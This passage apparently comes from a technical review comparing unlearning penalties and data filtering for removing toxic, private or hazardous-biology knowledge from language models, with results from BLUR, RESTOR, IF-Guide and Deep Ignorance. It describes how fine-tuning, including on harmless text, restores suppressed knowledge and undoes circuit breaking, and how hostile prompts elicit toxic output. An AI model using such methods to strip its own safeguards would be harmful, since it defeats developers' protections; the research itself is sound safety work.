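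The approach suits private facts better than dangerous knowledge. A name or an address is easy to mark, but the hazardous part of a protocol may be a combination of ordinary words, such as a temperature and a duration. Zhou and colleagues distinguish suppressing particular sequences, which is their task, from removing a whole field of hazardous knowledge.

### What retain terms can repair

The same study shows how much a loss on the retain set can affect the results. MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting copyrighted text, has one task based on news articles and another on the Harry Potter books. The table gives scores for answering questions about the forget and retain sets, using Llama-2-7B for news and another 7-billion-parameter model for books. "Targeted" is the complete method of Zhou and colleagues, with DistilBERT identifying the words.

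| Model | News: forget set | News: retain set | Books: forget set | Books: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Ascent, NPO or targeted, no retain loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ascent with retain loss | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.7 |
| NPO with retain loss | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0 | 10.6 |
| Targeted with retain loss | 54.7 | 43.7 | 3.0 | 40.2 |

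Without a retain loss, all three methods destroyed the model's knowledge of both the forget set and the retain set, so sparing ordinary words was not enough to protect it. With a retain loss, NPO and the targeted method preserved most of the knowledge meant to be kept on the news task. But they also preserved much of the knowledge meant to be forgotten, and the targeted method ended closer to the original model than to the retrained one. On the books task, the targeted method kept over half of the knowledge in the retain set while forgetting more than retraining would have.

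A retain loss also protects some texts better than others. Dolgova and Stich analyze a related method for logistic regression, which trains the forgotten examples toward random labels and the retained ones toward their true labels. In the limit, with the whole retain set included, the model agrees with the retrained model on every retained training example. It can still disagree on new examples that resemble the forgotten ones, because the retain set does not determine the model's behavior on them. A developer who checks for damage only on the retain set would miss these disagreements.

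Adding a retain loss can also fail altogether. When Mavrothalassitis and colleagues alternated ascent and retain steps on image classifiers, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Some runs succeeded on one forget set, but removing 0.2 percent of the data took about a quarter as much compute as full retraining.

### Questions that mix the two kinds of knowledge

Benchmarks usually test forgotten and retained knowledge with separate questions, but a real user's question can involve both. For example, a patient might ask whether Botox is suitable for migraines, and Botox's active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called BLUR to test such overlap.

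Hu and colleagues' simplest test joins a question about the forget set to an unrelated harmless one. For example, one prompt combines a question about cloning part of a norovirus with a request to state Euler's theorem. They measured the share of words in the original model's answer to the harmless question that reappeared in the same order in the new answer.

On WMDP questions, a Zephyr-7B model treated with gradient ascent scored 0.23 when given a harmless question alone and 0.06 when that question was paired with a harmful one. For NPO, the scores were 0.19 and 0.06. On questions about Harry Potter and about famous people, combining the questions typically cut scores to between a third and a half of their original level.

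Adding a KL term barely helped. On the combined WMDP questions, it raised ascent's score from 0.06 to 0.08 and lowered NPO's from 0.06 to 0.03. When asked only about Euler's theorem, one model trained with ascent and a KL term gave a roughly correct answer mixed with nonsense symbols. When the norovirus question came first, the model produced a long run of one repeated symbol and never reached the theorem.

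These numbers probably overstate the damage. Any model that has to answer two questions may word the second answer differently or more briefly, which would lower its score, and Hu and colleagues do not report the untreated model's score on the combined questions. The repeated symbols are better evidence of damage, since the untreated model answered both parts.

Another BLUR test gave a different ranking of methods. It replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forget set, so an algebra question might include the name of a viral protein among its answers. Accuracy under RMU fell from 61 to 50 percent, while accuracy under ascent and NPO changed by less than one percentage point. Hu and colleagues suggest that the ascent and NPO penalties make the unwanted terms improbable, so the model is less likely to choose them. RMU's scrambled activations seem to interfere with how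 the model processes the whole question.

### Whether the truth comes back

Some training data is harmful because it is false. A model may give correct answers about a fact until it trains on documents that contradict it, and the developer then wants to restore the correct answers. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether penalizing the false documents does this.

Researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people. GPT-4 wrote 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, each repeated about 60 times. In the main experiment, each passage also contained 20 true facts about unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on these passages reduced its accuracy on the test questions from about 66 percent to 46 percent.

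The researchers next penalized the same passages, with general web text as the retain set and no documents chosen to supply the correct facts. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy further, to 35 percent, while NPO raised it to 63 percent. Deleting the passages would have left the model as it was before fine-tuning, so NPO came within three points of the accuracy that deletion would have given.

The table follows two groups of questions through the penalty.

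| Outcome | Ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the false passages had spoiled: correct again | 21% | 73% |
| Spoiled answers: wrong in a new way | 66% | 20% |
| Spoiled answers: unchanged | 12% | 6% |
| Answers that had stayed correct: now wrong | 32% | 4% |

Both penalties removed most of the false answers but differed in what replaced them. When a penalty lowers the probability of a false answer, the next most likely answer takes its place, and this may be the true one if the model had once learned the fact well. Consistent with this, Rezaei and colleagues found that NPO restored facts the original model had learned well, such as citizenship, more often than those it had not, such as causes of death or awards. Ascent keeps changing the model after the false answer is gone, and probably damages the true answer too.

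The harmless sentences in the passages also affected accuracy. After gradient ascent, accuracy was 48 percent when the passages contained only the false facts, compared with 35 percent when they included the harmless sentences. With NPO, removing the harmless sentences lowered accuracy slightly, to 60 percent.

Recovery was easier in this set-up than it would usually be, because the false passages came last in training and both the fine-tuning and the penalty changed the same small set of added parameters. In a harder test, the researchers replaced common names in ordinary encyclopedia passages with the names of five of the 50 people, which gave the model varied false information about them. Accuracy on these people fell from 67 to 31 percent, and no penalty raised it above 33 percent. NPO can therefore recover true knowledge hidden by a limited set of false claims, but these results don't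 show that it can undo damage from diverse false text.

### What toxicity filters remove

Deletion can leave a model without text it needs, though it cannot push the model away from the truth in this way. The early evidence comes from attempts to make models less toxic. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu and colleagues (2021) found that detoxification disproportionately raised models' perplexity on text with features of African-American English and text that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

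They traced the problem to the training data for toxicity classifiers, where these features are unusually common in text labeled toxic. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of toxicity. Such errors threaten two requirements that Welbl and colleagues (2021) distinguish in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A model should be able to handle both text about different groups and text written by those groups in their own dialects.

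A filter's low overall error rate can hide a large loss in a small part of the corpus. Suppose a dialect makes up 1 percent of a corpus of harmless documents, and a classifier wrongly flags 20 percent of the documents in that dialect but only 1 percent of the others. The overall error rate is about 1.2 percent, even though the filter removes a fifth of the documents in the dialect. A penalty based on the same labels could do more harm, because it would train the model against the dialect instead of only reducing the model's exposure to it.

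Toxicity filters can also weaken useful skills by removing text that really is toxic. According to the survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), Longpre and colleagues (2023) found that filtering made models less likely to generate toxic text, but also worse at generalizing and at identifying toxicity. Training on insults produces gradients that have much in common with those for recognizing insults, and little in common with those from a chemistry textbook. Recognizing insults is a harmless skill that developers may particularly want, since a model that moderates comments has to identify abuse.

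These findings are from 2021 to 2023, and later classifiers may make fewer such errors. But filtering with even a perfect classifier would still weaken a model's ability to detect toxicity, because it would remove the examples from which the model learns to do so.

### Why the case against quality filters does not settle the matter

More recently, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) questioned whether developers should filter web text at all. The researchers studied filters meant to remove low-quality text, such as pages full of repetition. They trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of random samples from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They trained for many passes over the data to find the lowest loss each version could achieve, regardless of how much compute it took.

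On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest models did better with most of the five filters than with no filter. At 330 million parameters and above, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually did better than those trained with any of the filters. The filters kept between 2 and 50 percent of the text, so models trained on filtered text soon had to repeat it, while models trained on the full sample could still learn from the text the filters had discarded.

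Large models could benefit even from deliberately scrambled text. Adding documents with their words in random order lowered the loss of a 330-million-parameter model, except at the largest amount added, which was eight times the size of the original sample. Shuffled documents still show which words tend to appear together, such as "Paris" and "France".

Unfiltered text does better than filtered text only with a lot of compute. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it pulled ahead after about one pass over the smallest sample, but took ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. They still expect filtering to help when compute is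 limited.

Mohri and colleagues measured the loss on general web text, educational pages and synthetic textbooks, where a lower loss is always better. A safety filter is supposed to make the model worse at something, so these results don't show that developers should keep harmful text. If large models can learn from text as poor as shuffled words, they can presumably also learn hazardous biology from badly written or fragmentary sources, which would be a reason to filter that subject more thoroughly.

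The two kinds of filter also remove different amounts of text. A quality filter may discard 98 percent of a corpus, so a model with enough compute runs short of data. The hazardous-biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed a little over 8 percent, leaving far more to train on.

The study also provides little evidence about fluent but false text. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough documents state it, as happened with the false biographies in *RESTOR*. They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. In a small check against exam questions in four subjects, many more of the matching documents supported the correct answer than contradicted it. This is somewhat reassuring about web text in general, but a developer who has already found a set of harmful documents can't rely on those documents being rare.

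Text that looks worthless can still improve a large model, so the harmless documents that a broad safety filter deletes by mistake are probably more useful for training than their quality suggests.

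## Penalties and deletion compared on the same pretraining data

Most of the penalties described so far are applied to a finished model, while deletion happens before training, so the timing could explain why their results differ. To compare the two directly, researchers train models on the same corpus and vary only how they treat the harmful text. Korbak and colleagues first did this in 2023, using models that are very small by current standards. Their study and the two from 2025 discussed below examine how a model writes, not the removal of a field of dangerous knowledge.

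### The objectives

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The targets were toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks PEP 8, the official style guide. An automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of code. The toxicity score was the probability of toxicity according to a classifier called Detoxify. The personal information score was the number of detected items, such as names and phone numbers, per character, and the code score was the number of style violations per character. The reward R is the negative of the score, so perfectly clean text has a reward of zero.

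Let π(x) be the probability that the model gives to document x, and let x¹, x² and so on be its sentences or lines. Ordinary training maximizes log π(x). Filtering maximizes

L_Filt(x) = log π(x) if the average of R over x is above t, and 0 otherwise,

where t is a threshold. Unlikelihood sorts the text sentence by sentence:

L_UL(x) = Σ log π(xⁱ | x^{<i}) + α Σ Σⱼ log(1 − π(xⱼⁱ | earlier tokens)).

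The first sum covers sentences with a reward above t. The second covers all the others, token by token, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Both formulas are objectives to maximize, so their signs are the opposite of those in a loss.

Conditional training neither deletes nor penalizes. It puts a label cⁱ, meaning "good" or "bad", in front of each sentence according to its reward, then trains on the labeled text in the ordinary way:

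L_Cond(x) = log π(c¹, x¹, c², x², …).

Every sentence keeps a weight of +1, so the model learns from toxic text but associates it with the "bad" label. Leaving about 1 percent of sentences unlabeled slightly improved general ability. To use the finished model, the developer starts its output with the "good" label. According to Korbak and colleagues, Google's PaLM 2 also used such labels on part of its pretraining data.

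The study also tested two methods from reinforcement learning, and both reduced unwanted output only slightly. The simpler one multiplies each sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β). It may have had little effect because toxic sentences kept too much weight. With β = 1, the setting used for toxicity, a sentence that was certainly toxic still had a weight of 0.37, compared with 1 for a clean one.

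### Results by target

Korbak and colleagues measured unwanted output by having each model write 4,096 samples without a prompt and averaging the samples' scores. They measured general ability by estimating each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from a Codex model for code. This divergence is larger when the small model assigns lower probability to the reference model's text. They also had another language model, InstructGPT, write hostile prompts over ten rounds, building each round on the prompts that had worked best.

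On toxicity, the average score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. The table compares the methods on each target.

| Result | Toxicity | Personal information | Python style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method with least unwanted output | Conditional | Conditional | Filtering |
| Reduction from unlikelihood | Large | Slight | Slight |
| Unlikelihood under hostile prompts | Most robust | Least robust | Better than ordinary training |
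| Unlikelihood on ability tests | Very low | Equal to ordinary training | Lowest |
| Filtering's distance from GPT-3 or Codex | Not the largest | Largest | Largest |

The unlikelihood model was much harder to prompt into toxic replies than the ordinary or conditional model. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, and the most effective one against the conditional model reached 0.16. Against the unlikelihood model, the most effective prompt the attacker found was the single letter "B", with an average of 0.008.

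The same model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a reading test of predicting the last word of a passage. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, it averaged only 68.8, compared with 72.1 for ordinary training, 71.4 for conditional training and 71.0 for filtering. On the task of recognizing whether a film review is positive, it scored 81.9. The ordinary model scored 89.0 and a model with no pretraining scored 79.9, so the penalty removed most of the benefit of pretraining on this task.

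One likely cause is that the penalty applied to sentences with a toxicity score above about 0.0008, which must have included many that no reader would call toxic. But the breadth of the penalty can't be the whole explanation, because the penalty for personal information was also broad, covering whole sentences that mentioned a person, place or organization. That model still read as well as the ordinary one and averaged 72.9 on GLUE.

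Unlikelihood has a weak effect on personal information because the penalty is strongest on tokens the model gives a high probability, and the model rarely gives a high probability to a particular surname or the next digit of a phone number. Making one digit less likely also makes the other nine more likely, and any of them would still complete a phone number.

For code, the chosen value of α was only 0.01, so the model learned almost nothing from lines with style errors. The experiment was therefore closer to a test of deleting single lines than of penalizing them. Effectively deleting these lines may have made the model worse at programming, since a line with bad spacing can still contain correct code.

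How much filtering reduces capability also depends on the measure. In the Python style task, the filtered model was the furthest from Codex in KL divergence. But on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was the only one of the models trained with feedback that matched ordinary training when allowed 100 attempts at each problem. KL divergence favors models trained like GPT-3 or Codex, so a model that has learned a cleaner style will score worse even if it programs equally well.

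None of the methods caused collapse. The unlikelihood models used as varied a vocabulary across samples as the ordinary models, but repeated words slightly more within each sample. Conditional training, and to some extent filtering, reduced variety across samples but left repetition within them about normal. The increase in repetition from unlikelihood was probably small because the penalty has less effect as a token becomes improbable, and because ordinary training on the remaining sentences continued throughout.

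### How fair the comparison was

Filtering and unlikelihood also differed in the amount of text they acted on, since filtering removed whole documents and unlikelihood penalized individual sentences. Suppose one sentence in a 50-sentence document has a toxicity score of 0.9 and the rest score 0.0005. The average is about 0.018, more than 20 times the filter's threshold of roughly 0.0008, so filtering discards all 50 sentences. Unlikelihood penalizes the toxic sentence and trains normally on the other 49. Some of filtering's side effects therefore come from deleting whole documents, and Rathi and Radford later showed that deleting only tokens does less harm to nearby subjects.

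The scorer used in training also graded the results. This matters little for Python style, because the style checker nearly defines the target. For toxicity, though, a model could learn to avoid only the kinds of insult that Detoxify recognizes, and its score would then improve more than its behavior. This problem affects every method in the study, but probably not equally.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) points out a different weakness of conditional training. The model learns to write toxic text, and only the label keeps it from doing so. Anyone who can download the model can change the label. Conditional training is therefore a reasonable choice for a model that users reach only through a company's servers, but a poor one for a model with public weights.

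### Feedback only at the end of training

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the methods work as well when applied late in training. They took ordinary models that had completed 50 or 90 percent of their training and used each of the five methods for the remainder. On all three targets, none of these models matched one given conditional training from the start. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with the best late method over the last half of the tokens, and 0.0023 with the best over the last tenth. Under hostile prompting, the model given conditional training throughout took ten rounds to reach the score that a late-trained model reached after one.

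Late conditional training was at a disadvantage, however, because adding two new labels to the vocabulary of a partly trained model noticeably worsened it for the first 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. But even a tenth of all training is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning, so the gap could be larger in practice.

A later experiment points the same way. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with a warning tag scattered through unsafe passages. During generation, the method discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on harmless mathematics problems and tried to elicit harmful answers. The attacks succeeded about 8 percent of the time when the tags were in the pretraining data and about 30 percent when they appeared only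 in fine-tuning.

The timing of the tags probably explains only part of this difference. The first model also seems to have trained on rewritten harmful pages, sample refusals and moral lessons, while the second had standard pretraining. Those additions lowered the success rate from 38.8 to 20 percent even without tags.

### Choosing tokens by their influence

Korbak and colleagues penalized whole sentences. Coalson, Bae and colleagues, in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), instead looked for the individual tokens that make a model toxic. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data counted slightly more. The score of a token is

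S = −(g_tox − g_safe) · H⁻¹∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss on that token. The vectors g_tox and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless text, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Apart from the correction for curvature, H⁻¹, this is the same kind of inner product that predicts damage to nearby knowledge. Subtracting g_safe removes tokens such as "the", which help the model predict all kinds of text.

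The method marks the top 1 percent of tokens by score and ranks documents by how many marked tokens they contain and how high the scores are. It then works down the ranking, selecting the marked tokens and one neighbor on each side, until it has 2 percent of the corpus. Writing T for the selected tokens, the loss is

L = −Σ_{j not in T} log pⱼ + λ Σ_{j in T} log pⱼ.

Setting λ = 0 gives the selected tokens no weight, which is deletion. Coalson and colleagues chose λ = 1, which gives each selected token a weight of −1 and is gradient ascent.

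They trained four models from scratch on one billion tokens of web text, going over the text four times. For comparison, they also trained models on text in which clean text replaced either examples with banned words or examples that Detoxify rated above 0.25. The "toxic" columns below give the percentage of prompts for which Detoxify rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic. The filter in the table is the one based on Detoxify.

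| Model | Toxic: ordinary | Toxic: filtered | Toxic: IF-Guide | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: filtered | Perplexity: IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 56.0 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 25.8 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 57.5 | 33.4 | 8.5 | 20.8 | 20.6 | 21.9 |
| Pythia-1B | 59.1 | 35.7 | 6.5 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 59.3 | 35.0 | 8.5 | 17.8 | 17.7 | 23.0 |

The penalty reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, but it also worsened general performance, especially in larger models. Perplexity rose by 4 percent in the smallest model and by 29 percent in the Llama model, while filtering left it almost unchanged. The Llama model's accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.7 percent to 44.5 percent with the penalty and to 49.5 percent with filtering. Coalson and colleagues blame the small training set and expect the penalty to do better with more data, but they had no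 larger pretraining run to test this.

Like the filter, DPO applied after ordinary pretraining did worse than the penalty, with 33 to 48 percent of prompts still leading to a toxic continuation. A method that uses a separate reward model to adjust token probabilities during generation did better than DPO, at 9 to 14 percent, but it slows down every use of the model.

### Separating the choice of text from its treatment

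In the first table for IF-Guide, the filter and the penalty acted on different text, so a difference in results could come from the method or the text. An additional experiment with Pythia-410M helps separate these two effects.

| Text chosen by | Treatment | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary training | 57.5 | 20.8 | 47.6 |
| Detoxify | Deletion | 33.4 | 20.6 | 46.4 |
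| Detoxify | Penalty | 21.1 | 88.4 | 16.9 |
| Influence | Deletion | 26.3 | 20.8 | 48.2 |
| Influence | Penalty | 8.5 | 21.9 | 46.2 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they use the same selection method and differ only in λ. Deleting the tokens cut toxicity by more than half with no measurable side effects. Penalizing them instead brought toxicity two thirds lower than deletion did, but slightly reduced fluency. On text selected with Detoxify, the penalty quadrupled perplexity, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to the many harmless tokens in the flagged passages. The selection method affected deletion much less, although the two Detoxify rows may not have used exactly the same text.

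The penalty was also sensitive to its settings. Raising λ above 1 made the models repeat tokens endlessly, and the toxicity measures rose above 80 percent. Selecting 2.5 percent of the corpus instead of 2 percent raised perplexity from 21.9 to 26.3. Coalson and colleagues searched for good settings for their own method but report only one threshold for the filter, so the comparison favors the penalty. A developer training a very large model could not run many trials to find good settings.

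IF-Guide's advantage over filtering is smaller, but still present, when the output is graded with another classifier. ToxiGen-RoBERTa detects subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes, and was not used to choose the training text. With this classifier, the percentage of prompts with a toxic continuation in Pythia-1B fell from 56 to 41 with filtering and to 23 with IF-Guide. The improvement from IF-Guide was therefore less than threefold, compared with ninefold when measured with Detoxify.

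IF-Guide also worked on models that had already been pretrained, including a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Fine-tuning with the penalty on up to 800 million tokens reduced the percentage of toxic outputs by a factor of 4 to 11, about as much as using it throughout pretraining, and raised perplexity by at most 6.5 percent. Korbak and colleagues had found that introducing feedback late worked clearly worse, but they compared it mainly with conditional training and measured unprompted text. The benefit of starting early seems to depend on the method.

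One test by Coalson and colleagues suggests that their penalized model could still write toxic text but had learned to suppress it. They computed the average difference between the model's activations on toxic and harmless prompts, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model was writing. This raised toxicity to the maximum, whereas subtracting it from the ordinary model's activations lowered toxicity. The test doesn't support this interpretation if the altered model was producing nonsense that the classifier took for abuse. Coalson and colleagues describe their models as avoiding toxic concepts entirely. When they read out the predictions of Pythia-1B's intermediate layers, toxic words never had an average probability above 0.004.

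Scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours on one high-end processor with a 1-billion-parameter model, or 7.5 hours with a 160-million-parameter model and some shortcuts. On average, only 45 percent of the selected tokens were the same across models of different sizes and families, but the selections worked about equally well. Coalson and colleagues say the method is not yet practical for commercial training runs, which use trillions of tokens.

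### Unlikelihood against masking

IF-Guide uses gradient ascent, so it doesn't show how a gentler penalty would compare. Wang and colleagues compared unlikelihood with loss masking, which leaves the deleted tokens in the model's input. They resumed training OLMo 1B, an open model, from a point near the end of its pretraining. Its developers had filtered its data for toxicity. Wang and colleagues mixed 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit discussions into the last 4 billion tokens. A classifier labeled 97 million of these harmless, 81 million possibly toxic and 34 million definitely toxic.

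The masked model skipped the loss on both definitely toxic and possibly toxic tokens. The unlikelihood model penalized only the definitely toxic tokens and trained normally on the possibly toxic ones, because penalizing those too had made the model slightly worse. Both models wrote less toxic text and recognized toxicity better than a model trained normally on everything.

The masking and unlikelihood models had the same perplexity on ordinary web text, but on harmless Reddit text it was 17.1 with masking and 17.9 with unlikelihood. The model trained normally on everything scored 17.4. It differed from the unlikelihood model only in its treatment of the definitely toxic tokens, less than 1 percent of the total, so the penalty on those tokens accounts for the increase from 17.4 to 17.9. The damage was small and appeared only on text that resembled the penalized text. OLMo had seen little toxic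 text, so it would have given many of the insults low probabilities, and much of the penalty would have fallen on the ordinary words around them.

In a second experiment, masking and unlikelihood did act on exactly the same tokens. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about the invented authors in TOFU and tried to stop it from writing their names.

| Treatment of names | Answers containing a name (%) | Fully correct answers (%) |
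|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 34.3 | 28.2 |
| Masking | 4.1 | 20.8 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5 | 22.3 |

Masking alone achieved most of the reduction, and the difference in correct answers between masking and unlikelihood is within the variation between runs. In IF-Guide, adding the penalty achieved much more than deletion alone. The two results may differ because of how completely the labels cover the unwanted text. Every author's name is easy to mark, so masking leaves no examples that teach the model to write one. IF-Guide selects 2 percent of tokens, which leaves other toxic text in the corpus. A penalty can counteract what the model learns from that text, but deletion cannot. A penalty is therefore most useful when the labels miss much of the harmful text but rarely include harmless text.

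## How fast suppressed knowledge returns under later fine-tuning

Most of these comparisons tested models right after training. But anyone can fine-tune a model once its developer publishes the weights, and some companies that keep their weights private sell fine-tuning as a service. A model that can't answer dangerous questions at release may be able to after a few hours of fine-tuning.

### Accuracy, token counts and a control

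Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi all measured relearning by counting the fine-tuning tokens a model needs to match the unfiltered baseline, which puts very different models on one scale. Other researchers fix the amount of fine-tuning and report the model's accuracy on test questions afterward. Accuracy is easier to relate to misuse, but it depends on how much fine-tuning they chose. A model that still guesses at random after 100 steps may match the baseline after 1,000.

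A rise in accuracy can also mean that the fine-tuning taught the model the answers for the first time. To rule this out, researchers test the model on facts the fine-tuning text doesn't contain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows a procedure Deeb and Roger proposed in 2024, which is to suppress a set of facts, fine-tune the model on 80 percent of them, and test it on the other 20 percent. The two groups of facts share as little information as possible.

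Fine-tuning can improve a model's guesses even on held-out questions, for example by familiarizing it with the subject's vocabulary. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the same fine-tuning to a control model that never saw the forget set. Suppose a suppressed model's accuracy rises from 25 to 45 percent. If the control rises to 43 percent, nearly all of the improvement came from what the fine-tuning taught, whereas if it reaches only 27 percent, most came from knowledge still in the suppressed model's parameters.

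In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used such a control to test whether a model can behave exactly as if it had never seen the text and still retain knowledge from it. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

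When fine-tuned on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random parameters and went through the same imitation training, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. An arithmetic experiment, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

Before the fine-tuning, all three models gave almost the same outputs, so the difference must have come from what the bilingual model's parameters still contained. This is a problem for any penalty applied to a finished model, because the bilingual model had reached the target that such penalties only approximate, and its Korean still came back quickly.

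### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest test of whether deletion holds up better. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a higher share of instructional and specialist text in an annealing phase.

The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for keywords that a separate language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of the keywords, more than 90 percent of the corpus, stay in without further review. The rest go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, which decides whether each one is really about the unwanted subject. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train a model.

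For the web text, however, the researchers used the keyword list alone and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the total. For one filtered model, they applied the same rule to the annealing data and removed 9.4 percent. For another, they applied both filtering stages to that data and removed 5 percent. The strong results therefore come mostly from a crude filter that removed many documents flagged by mistake. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models' training reached 550 billion tokens.

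The baseline scored only about 50 percent on the WMDP biology questions, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter tests of what the models knew. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other presents each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

The filtered models did worse than the baseline on the first test but retained some knowledge. They did no better than chance on the second. They showed no clear loss on tests of common sense, reading and subjects other than biology.

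For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-hoc method, to the unfiltered model. It trains small added adapters to make the model's activations on forget-set text perpendicular to the original ones, while keeping activations on the retain set the same. A second version also trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations to bring out the unwanted answers. Both versions resemble RMU. The researchers tested neither gradient ascent nor unlikelihood, so their comparison between filtering and post-hoc suppression provides little direct evidence about those penalties.

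Circuit breaking and filtering were about equally effective before any fine-tuning. The researchers then trained each model on the biological-threat documents for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as the circuit-broken ones. This is a larger advantage than Rathi and Radford or Shilov and colleagues found for document filters over RMU, though those studies used smaller models and measured how many tokens it took to reach a fixed loss.

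The test ended at 305 million tokens, less than 0.06 percent of what the model had originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect the scarcity of good text to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to build, even though they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. It is unknown how much this would deter a well-funded group.

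The two approaches differed most clearly under unrelated fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles instead of biological-threat documents, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Since the same articles taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along. A company could therefore accidentally undo the safeguard by fine-tuning a circuit-broken model on its own harmless documents.

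### Knowledge from the prompt, and false facts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information that a user supplies. They wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the abstract containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models did well. Models with circuit breaking, filtered or not, mostly failed to use the abstract, because the method disrupts how a model processes text on the subject. But none of the defenses worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied abstracts.

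How much this weakness matters depends on who controls the model. Someone who can find the right paper and paste it into a prompt can also read it, so the model helps them less than it would if it had been trained on the subject. A company that runs a filtered model on its own servers could even benefit from the weakness by connecting the model to a specialist database only for users it trusts.

The researchers also tried to go further than deletion by teaching the model false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two versions of the biological-threat documents, one with errors that a non-expert would not notice and one with radical changes. They mixed these documents into the annealing phase, hoping that a model with false beliefs would be harder to retrain than one with none.

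The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly, but they often raised the filtered models' scores on the tests of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents taught enough of the subject's vocabulary and style to help with guessing. Because each document was rewritten separately, the errors may also have been inconsistent with one another. This failure doesn't show that the approach is impossible, since Anthropic had earlier changed a model's beliefs with synthetic documents, but false documents about a subject also teach some true things about it.

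### Relearning after ascent and NPO

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence on penalties in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. They suppressed knowledge in finished models with several methods, then fine-tuned the models on text related to the forget set that didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

In one experiment, the forget set was the WMDP material on biology and cybersecurity, and the fine-tuning text was general paragraphs based on public articles. GPT-4 graded the models' answers to 70 questions on a scale from 1 to 10, and the table shows the scores for Zephyr-7B. In another experiment, a Llama-2-7B model had memorized an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel. The researchers suppressed the excerpt, fine-tuned the model on general facts about three of the characters, and then measured the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text, where 1 is a perfect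 match.

| Method | WMDP: suppressed | WMDP: fine-tuned | Novel: suppressed | Novel: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 1.3 | 6.2 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 1.3 | 6.1 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Ascent with KL term | 2.2 | 6.1 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| NPO | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| No suppression | 5.9 | – | 0.84 | – |

The WMDP scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned. After ascent and fine-tuning, the model scored higher than it had originally, which suggests that the grade partly reflects how well the answer is written. Ascent had left the model barely able to write, and almost any fine-tuning on good prose would improve its writing. The results on the novel are stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. General facts about the characters cannot teach a model to continue a particular page word for word, so the passages must still have been in the parameters.

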